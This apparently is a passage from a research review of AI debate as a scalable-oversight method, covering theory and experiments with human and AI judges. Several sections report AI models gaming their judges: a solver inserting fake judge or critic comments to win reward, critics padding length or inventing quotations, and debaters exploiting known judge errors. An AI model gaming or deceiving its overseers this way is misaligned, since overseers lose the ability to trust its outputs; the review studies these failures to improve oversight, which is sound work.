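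*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a 2026 Google DeepMind study, reports that a model trained directly on an AI judge's scores for mathematics learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The study also found that debate reduced the problem, which suggests that an opponent can expose some of these exploits even to a fallible judge.

### Prover–estimator debate

A debate can also fail because the honest debater cannot find the flaw in the other side's argument. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, but finding its factors would take far too long. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which, so he is likely to challenge the wrong one and lose.

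Theorists call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it also arose in earlier debate experiments. One solution, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), limits how much work the honest debater needs to do. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check, so following a single path through it saves much less work.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what Bob has to do. Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator:

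1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Alice chooses a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 on it. At the last level, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's probabilities.

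Alice earns a reward when she correctly predicts whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and Bob loses the same amount. Suppose she hides one false subclaim among ten, and neither debater can tell which it is. Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw among ten more subclaims at the next level, the error shrinks to at most 1 point, so she gains little from an argument whose flaw she cannot find either.

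Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can limit a dishonest Alice to a small average gain, using a limited multiple of her computing power. The multiple grows at least eightfold with each extra subclaim per level, so the method suits arguments that split into a few parts at a time.

An honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most probability *e* of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most probability *ρe* of being wrong, for some fixed *ρ*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that *ρ* is 4 for the claim that most studies support a drug when two thirds of them do. For an argument that needs all 40 of its subclaims to be true, *ρ* is 40.

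The protocol rejects true claims that have no stable argument, because it cannot distinguish them from false ones. Even with a stable argument, the guaranteed reward for honesty is small. For an argument with *d* levels below the top, it is 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup>, or 1/256 of a point when *ρ* is 4 and *d* is 3. The final human judgement can be worth up to one point. If a person wrongly rejected a true subclaim in one debate in 100, the expected loss could exceed Alice's guaranteed reward.

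The theorem does not cover such errors, because it defines the correct answers to the simplest questions as the human oracle's answers. The oracle also gives one fixed answer to each question, so it cannot represent a pool of supervisors who disagree. Bob does best by predicting the human's answer, even when that answer is false. If people believe that a small trial rules out a risk, the debaters reason from that belief as if it were a fact. Prover–estimator debate therefore does not address flaws that the judge cannot see, although it helps with flaws that the debaters cannot find.

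Shared errors can also weaken the evidence for a stable argument. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an unreviewed note by a newcomer to the field, examines a part of the 2025 version that takes a majority vote over pieces of evidence. If all the pieces depend on the same faulty source, the vote doesn't protect against that source's errors, and checking each piece separately would not reveal the shared dependence.

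Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised the definition of stability in 2026, after three new co-authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem. The new definition limits only how often each subclaim is wrong, so it covers subclaims that fail together. The resulting guarantee is weaker, because the chance of a wrong conclusion falls only in proportion to the error rate of the subclaims, and adding more evidence with the same weakness does not reduce it.

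### Few questions for the judge

If a debate needs only a few human judgements, a developer can put far more resources into each. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how few judgements are enough. They define a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read from the debate and the original input to decide correctly.

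Their main technique is cross-examination. Alice writes out every step of a computation, and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step. If each step combines two inputs into one output, a computation with *m* steps requires at most

$$\log_2(m) + 3$$

bits. For about a million steps, this comes to 23. Twenty of those bits tell the judge where to look, and the other three are the step's output and its two inputs. For every problem that an efficient debate can settle, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the length of the input. No debate can do much better when the answer depends on the whole input.

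One person who spent a minute on each of a million steps would need over 16,000 hours. Nine experts could instead each spend a whole day on the disputed step, about 72 hours in total. They could look up what they did not know and would have little reason to rush, so asking fewer questions could improve both competence and effort. A company could also afford to pay them well and check their work.

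But the verdict now depends on the judge's answer to a single question, which a debater chooses, so even a judge with high average accuracy can reach the wrong verdict. Suppose the judge misjudges only one step in 10,000. A computation with a million steps then contains about 100 that the judge would get wrong. If Bob knows where those steps are, he can lie about Alice's correct work and win by pointing to one of them.

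The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes a judge who never misreads a step and debaters with unlimited ability. It also counts every bit equally, however hard it is to judge. A judge can check the output of a logic gate in a moment, but experts may disagree about whether a trial is relevant to older patients. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many questions a debate would need if some of them concerned human values.

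### Checks with a known chance of error

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, September 2026) instead treats the truth as independent of the person's judgement. In its protocol, one AI system defends a claim that is either true or false, and a person tests the claim with a series of checks, which they may carry out wrongly. Each passed check adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim when the total reaches a threshold. They reject it if a check fails or time runs out.

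Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim stays below a chosen level, whatever strategy the AI system uses. The proof requires limits, for each round, on how often a check can pass a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake carrying out the check.

One example is a randomised test of whether two large matrices were multiplied correctly. A person multiplies both sides of the claimed equation, AB = C, by a random column of zeros and ones and compares the results. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time. Suppose the person mistakenly rejects a correct product in 1% of checks but never misses a failure.

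| Checks required | Wrong product accepted, at most | Correct product accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99% |
| 5 | 3% | 95% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 82% |

More checks reduce false acceptances but give a careful, fallible person more chances to reject something true. Tiredness makes this worse, because the person has to spread a fixed amount of effort over more checks.

Random choice also partly solves the problem of which distribution to use. If the person picks the check at random, the AI system cannot steer the review towards a particular weakness. But random checks can be too weak to help much. If a conference schedule breaks one of its 40 requirements, a random check finds the fault only 2.5% of the time. The organiser would need 119 random checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, and would do better to check all 40 requirements once.

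The protocol suits claims that break down into checks with known error rates, but many judgements in scalable oversight can't be broken down this way. For example, nobody has a random test that exposes a misleading safety argument half the time. The limit on human mistakes must also hold for anything the AI system presents, so a usually accurate person with a systematic blind spot may not meet it. Zhang and colleagues tested the approach only with AI models in both roles, and the human error rates in their theory remain unmeasured. In their tests, answers that survived questioning were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others.

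## Experiments with debate judges and juries

Only experiments can show how many errors judges make, which can then be compared with the number that debate tolerates in theory. Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer that is right half the time. Consultancy imitates a bad case of RLHF, where the rater hears only the model's side. If judges do better after a debate than after a consultancy, the opposing debater probably helped.

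### Early experiments on reading comprehension

The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who knew a long text to write convincing arguments for a right answer and a wrong one. Reading these arguments did not improve the accuracy of judges who had not read the full text. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well without any arguments.

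Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a better result with longer debates and skilled debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Two people who had read a science-fiction story debated a question about it, and could show the judge short, verified quotations. The judge could not see the rest of the story, but could question the debaters and decide when to end the debate. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the figures were 78% and 80%, partly because GPT-4 quoted less useful evidence and was bad at lying.

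These judges were not typical raters. The 19 people who took turns as debaters and judges included 12 members of New York University's debating team and six members of the research team, and a leaderboard gave them a reason to try hard. Even so, the researchers attributed 38% of the roughly two dozen wrong verdicts after debates at least partly to a judge missing a clear argument from the honest debater. In 25% of the wrong verdicts, the judge had stopped after a single round. Judges also varied in ability, and the best two were right in all 36 debates they judged.

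Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had humans judge debates between AI models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They recruited 30 people through an annotation platform, trained them and kept 21 based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their answers. These judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies, compared with about 60% for people who saw only the question and the two possible answers. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference. Selecting judges partly by agreement could remove people who are right when most are wrong, though the remaining judges did well on these questions.

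Khan and colleagues also used an AI judge to test the effect of more persuasive debaters. They generated several arguments at each turn and kept the one that another model rated most convincing. This made the judge more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies, since a persuasive consultant is equally persuasive when wrong. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found a similar pattern in debaters trained to win. In one-turn tests, models trained to debate helped judges more than models trained as consultants, even when judges saw two opposing arguments in both cases.

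In the experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, the judge's main handicap was not having the story, and debaters could partly make up for this by quoting from it. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story that supports its answer. A judge who has all the evidence but does not understand it, like the schoolteacher in the ibuprofen example, needs help understanding it instead.

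### Judges who start from a false belief

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues studied judges' beliefs without using a hidden text. They wrote true and false statements about ten technologies, recruited judges through Prolific, and kept 507 people's responses. Each person first chose between two general statements, for example that someone had developed a reliable supersonic aircraft or that no one ever had. About half chose the false one.

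Participants then chose between two more specific statements. On supersonic flight, for example, the choices were that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which is true, or that it had funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. In the main debate condition, participants next read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and chose again. Each person judged only one debate. In another condition, the final question was about a related statement that the debate had not covered.

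| Condition | People | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, same question afterwards | 92 | 41% | 58% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, related question afterwards | 89 | 51% | 58% | – | – |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51% | 49% | 16 | 18 |

The gain in the first row is statistically significant, but it depends on 23 people who changed their minds. Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain. Final accuracy differed by only 9 percentage points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size, and the debate group started 10 points lower. The changes in accuracy differed by 19 points, with a rough 95% interval of 2 to 36 points calculated from the counts in the table.

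Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57% to 73% without making them more accurate. After debate, average confidence rose from 58% to 68%, and accuracy also rose.

Debate did not fully overcome a false starting belief. Accuracy on the specific question rose from 62% to 70% among people who began with the true general belief, and from 20% to 44% among those who began with the false one. Neither change is significant on its own after correction for the number of tests. If the second group's true accuracy after debate is about 44%, debate more than doubles the chance that one such judge is right, but the majority of a jury of nine, with independent errors, would be right only 36% of the time.

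The related question tests whether people learned something general or only picked a side. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over, because final accuracy was almost the same in both debate conditions. But the result leaves this open, since the 58% accuracy in the second condition was not significantly better than guessing, and the difference between the conditions could plausibly be anything from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other.

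The task was also much simpler than most tasks scalable oversight is meant for. Judges settled a single fact rather than follow a long argument or check research. The researchers wrote the statements without having experts verify them. They also assigned each debater a statement to defend, so debaters could not search for the claims most likely to fool a judge, as trained debaters would.

### Votes and discussion among people

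The same experiment provides some of the first evidence on human juries in debate. To test voting, Carro and colleagues sorted participants after the fact into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, then calculated how each group would have voted before and after reading it. They also tried weighting each vote by the person's stated confidence.

| Rule | Groups right before debate | Groups right after debate |
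|---|---|---|
| Plain majority | 43% | 63% |
| Weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |

Confidence weighting scored highest, but it beat a plain majority by only two groups out of 72, both before and after the debate. Scores under both rules rose 19 points after the debate. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer weighting.

Most of the gain came from the debate rather than the voting. In two of the three experiments that supplied the groups, individual accuracy rose from 47% to 61%. By Condorcet's formula, the accuracy of majority votes in groups of three would have risen from 46% to 66% if errors were independent. The observed result is close to that, and after the debate, groups were only one or two percentage points more accurate than individuals.

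Stated confidence was more useful for deciding which verdicts to trust. Among people who were at least 75% confident after the debate, 74% were right, compared with 61% overall. Raising the threshold to 85% increased accuracy only to 75% and kept just 28% of the verdicts. A developer could use such a threshold to send doubtful cases to better judges, although about a quarter of the confident verdicts would still be wrong.

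Discussing a debate with other people did not make judges more accurate. In one condition, 127 people read a debate and then talked it over in small online groups for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after they read the debate, and was 62% after the discussion. Six people changed from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong, but average confidence rose from 66% to 71%.

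In another condition, each person discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite statements. People's accuracy rose from 54% before the discussion to 57% after, a change that chance could easily explain. The models had to defend a side, so the result is weak evidence about a mixed jury whose AI members try to find the right answer.

### Judges with opposed beliefs about COVID-19

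People often judge subjects on which they already have strong views. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) screened 650 people on Prolific and chose 34 who held mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These judges decided whether factual claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. They answered before and after an exchange with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and could question the AI systems. The researchers analysed 448 debate sessions and 448 consultant sessions.

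| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Sceptical | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |

Debate improved the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about 7 points. The study's headline figures for the benefit of debate are 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, but these compare accuracy after debate with accuracy after consultancy. The difference between the groups arose mainly because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate. They abandoned a right answer in 23% of consultancies but only 9% of debates. For sceptics, debate's advantage over consultancy was not statistically significant.

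The agreement between the two groups is encouraging, but this is a weaker test of false beliefs than the one by Carro and colleagues. Sceptics were initially right on 62% of the claims they later saw debated, almost as often as mainstream judges, so their general outlook was a poor predictor of whether they would get a particular claim wrong. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people with the false general belief were initially right only 20% of the time.

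Rahman and colleagues also measured how well judges' confidence matched their accuracy, using the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the probability a judge gives and the truth, so lower is better, and always answering "50%" would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate, which means their confidence was only slightly more informative than a constant 50%. After consultancy they scored 0.335, which means their confidence was misleading.

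The researchers then told GPT-4o to imitate each participant's background and beliefs. These imitations were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew whom they were addressing, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves. They may be better judges, but their higher accuracy makes them poor substitutes for people in an experiment on human error. Their verdicts matched those of the people they imitated only 66% of the time.

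### AI models as single judges

Developers may prefer AI judges because human verdicts are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues showed their debates to several models weaker than the debaters. When given no instructions about what to believe, the models could already answer most of the questions correctly before seeing the debates, and debate helped only some of the models.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
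|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% |

Only GPT-5.2's rise and Gemma's fall are statistically significant. Gemma is by far the smallest model in the table, and after the debate it showed almost none of the knowledge it had shown before. The larger models had little room to improve because their starting accuracy was already high.

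The researchers created judges who started out wrong by instructing models to hold the false general belief. Debate again affected the models differently, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro from 4% to 20% but lowering Claude Sonnet 4 from 13% to 8% and GPT-5.2 from 17% to 6%. These figures are hard to interpret as changes of mind, because the researchers told each model to answer from its assigned perspective but also to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false belief may have given more weight to the first instruction.

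### Panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues then built panels of three and seven AI judges and had them discuss the debates. Some panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and others mixed five models with varied demographic personas. In half of the panels, the researchers instructed most judges to hold the true belief, and in the other half, the false one. Panels that always followed their majority would therefore be right about half of the time.

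In panels of three identical judges, those in the minority after the debate changed their answer during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When panels had to reach a consensus, minority judges changed their answer 54% of the time and majority judges 5%, and the discussion lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%.

In panels of identical judges, minority judges who were right gave up the right answer 26% of the time, while those who were wrong adopted it 18% of the time. In mixed panels, minority judges gave up the right answer less often (19%) than they adopted it (26%). This gap was wider in mixed panels of seven, at 11% and 28%.

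Discussion helped mixed panels of seven, whose accuracy rose from 58% to 64%, while the accuracy of panels with identical members fell from 51% to 48%. The difference was smaller for panels of three and could be due to chance. The mixed panels varied both the models and the personas, so it is unclear which kind of diversity mattered. The experiment also did not test mixed panels that voted without discussion, the obvious alternative that would take less compute.

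Enlarging a panel from three judges to seven did not reliably improve accuracy under any rule. This would be expected if the judges tend to make the same errors, and studies of AI juries that grade answers without a debate have found similar results. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible three-member juries drawn from its five best small models. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, and no discussion was more accurate than its strongest participant.

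Rao and Callison-Burch found that models from different companies often make the same errors, so drawing a panel's judges from several companies may not make their errors independent. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) finds that judges' preferences depend on their model family in all four families it tested, so the choice of families can influence a panel's verdict even when the judges make different errors.

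### When an opponent helps a weaker judge

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic. Carro and colleagues report that when the judge could see all the information, debate offered little benefit over letting the judge answer directly, and that it could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Debate may therefore work best when the debaters know more than the judge but the judge can still follow their arguments.

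In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for a more specific condition under which debate helps judges. One AI model proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, and a critic said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this setup with consultancy, where only the proposer spoke. Unlike in most earlier experiments, the proposer always defended its own answer.

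Debate helped in three of five pairings of models, raising a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions by 14 to 16 points in the main tests. Most of the improvement came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, it made no measurable difference. The successful pairings had two things in common:

- The critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.
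- The judge checked what the critic said instead of merely summarising it.

In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked solutions much less often after receiving a critique. A judge that stops checking resembles a person who accepts an AI critique because it sounds expert. Because the study had only five pairings and these two problems occurred together, it can't show how much each one matters. Elasky and colleagues also found that later rounds of rebuttal had no measurable benefit. A single critique gave most of the benefit, which would make the method cheaper to run.

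Another approach requires less of the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two AI consultants with different answers look for exactly where they disagreed. Each could then keep its answer or adopt the other's. On difficult exam questions, weaker AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% of the time with debate.

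The judge here usually accepts whatever the consultants agree on, and Jiang and colleagues show mathematically that accuracy then depends mainly on the consultants. They assume that the consultants follow instructions and reason reliably, and acknowledge that their method is no safer than debate if one consultant is dishonest. The method could help a weak judge supervise cooperative systems, but scalable oversight is also meant to reveal when a system is not cooperative.

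### Training against a weak judge

In all the experiments with human judges, the AI systems stayed the same while people judged them. Training is a harder test, because the systems can adapt to the judge. Google DeepMind's August 2026 study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used a judge weaker than the model being trained. In the baseline, a solver wrote a solution to a mathematics problem and the judge decided whether its final answer was correct. In debate, a critic attacked the solution before the judge decided. The same model played solver and critic, and each role gained whatever share of the judge's votes the other lost.

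Without a critic, the solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. The solver learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on correct answers. The stability matters more than the extra two points, because a developer using the baseline on a task without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

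The critic also exploited the judge's preference for length. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it wrote ever longer attacks and won almost every time. The researchers prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer, though such a limit may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. They consider judge hacking the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. They describe a parallel study by Wells and colleagues in which the solver also became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

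One test comes close to varying the judge's effort. The researchers switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, so it could rarely solve the problems itself. Solvers without a critic then learned to fool it much faster. Adding a critic slowed this, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further, bringing accuracy close to that of ordinary debate with the stronger judge. But the arguments got worse, with the critic inventing quotations and the solver responding with accusations and text in capital letters.

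Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, examined how the judge's ability affects the damage from judge hacking. The study used small models, school mathematics problems and a single judge without a debate. None of the twelve combinations of model and judge raised average accuracy on new problems by more than 4 points, although the judges accepted more and more answers. One judge accepted a neatly explained solution whose last step wrongly added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

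The table shows the results of using five of the judges to train the smaller model. Ability here is the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Wang set each judge's threshold so that the judge initially accepted 80% of right answers.

| Judge | Ability at the start | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted late in training |
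|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.74 | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.84 | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.89 | 16% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.84 | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 0.83 | 27% | 89% |

Judges that were more accurate at the start generally accepted fewer wrong answers later, especially within one family of models. But the last two judges and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model started with almost equal accuracy, and later accepted between 76% and 89% of wrong answers. An accuracy test before training would not have revealed that difference. Even the best judge came to accept nearly half of the wrong answers.

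Wang also questions whether the gap in ability between judge and model determines how quickly the model learns to fool the judge during training. In one planned comparison, the pair in which the judge had the larger advantage failed 3.5 times sooner. Twelve combinations of judge and model are too few to settle this. In all but one of them, the judge was at least as large as the model it supervised, but scalable oversight has to work when the judge is weaker.

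### Effort, honesty and motive

These experiments vary some properties of a supervisor much more than others. Carro and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues compared people with different beliefs, and both measured confidence without trying to change it. The experiments that deliberately compared ability used AI judges. Michael and colleagues observed differences in ability among human judges but did not assign them to stronger and weaker groups.

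None of the four studies of human debate judges by Michael, Khan, Rahman, Carro and their colleagues varied the judges' effort, honesty or motive. Most of them also removed people who might have shown what low effort does. Carro and colleagues required a 95% approval rating on Prolific, then excluded anyone who failed an attention check or finished suspiciously fast. After also removing some responses at random to balance the groups, they kept about 507 of 690. Excluding inattentive participants is reasonable in a study of beliefs, but the 58% figure therefore comes from people who had probably read the debate.

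Careless judges would mostly shrink the benefit of debate. If 30% of judges in the main condition had skipped the debate and repeated their first answer, but were otherwise like the rest, final accuracy would have been 53% instead of 58%. Dishonest judges could reverse the benefit. If more than about 13% of judges had always voted for the false statement, most verdicts would have been wrong.

Researchers could test these cases with small changes to the existing designs. They could vary effort by paying some judges a flat fee and others a bonus for accuracy, while keeping people who rush in the sample. They could vary motive by privately offering some judges a bonus if a particular side wins, then checking whether the debate still changes their verdicts. Asking those judges for a second, confidential answer, with a reward for accuracy, would help distinguish people who had persuaded themselves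 from people who knowingly misreported.
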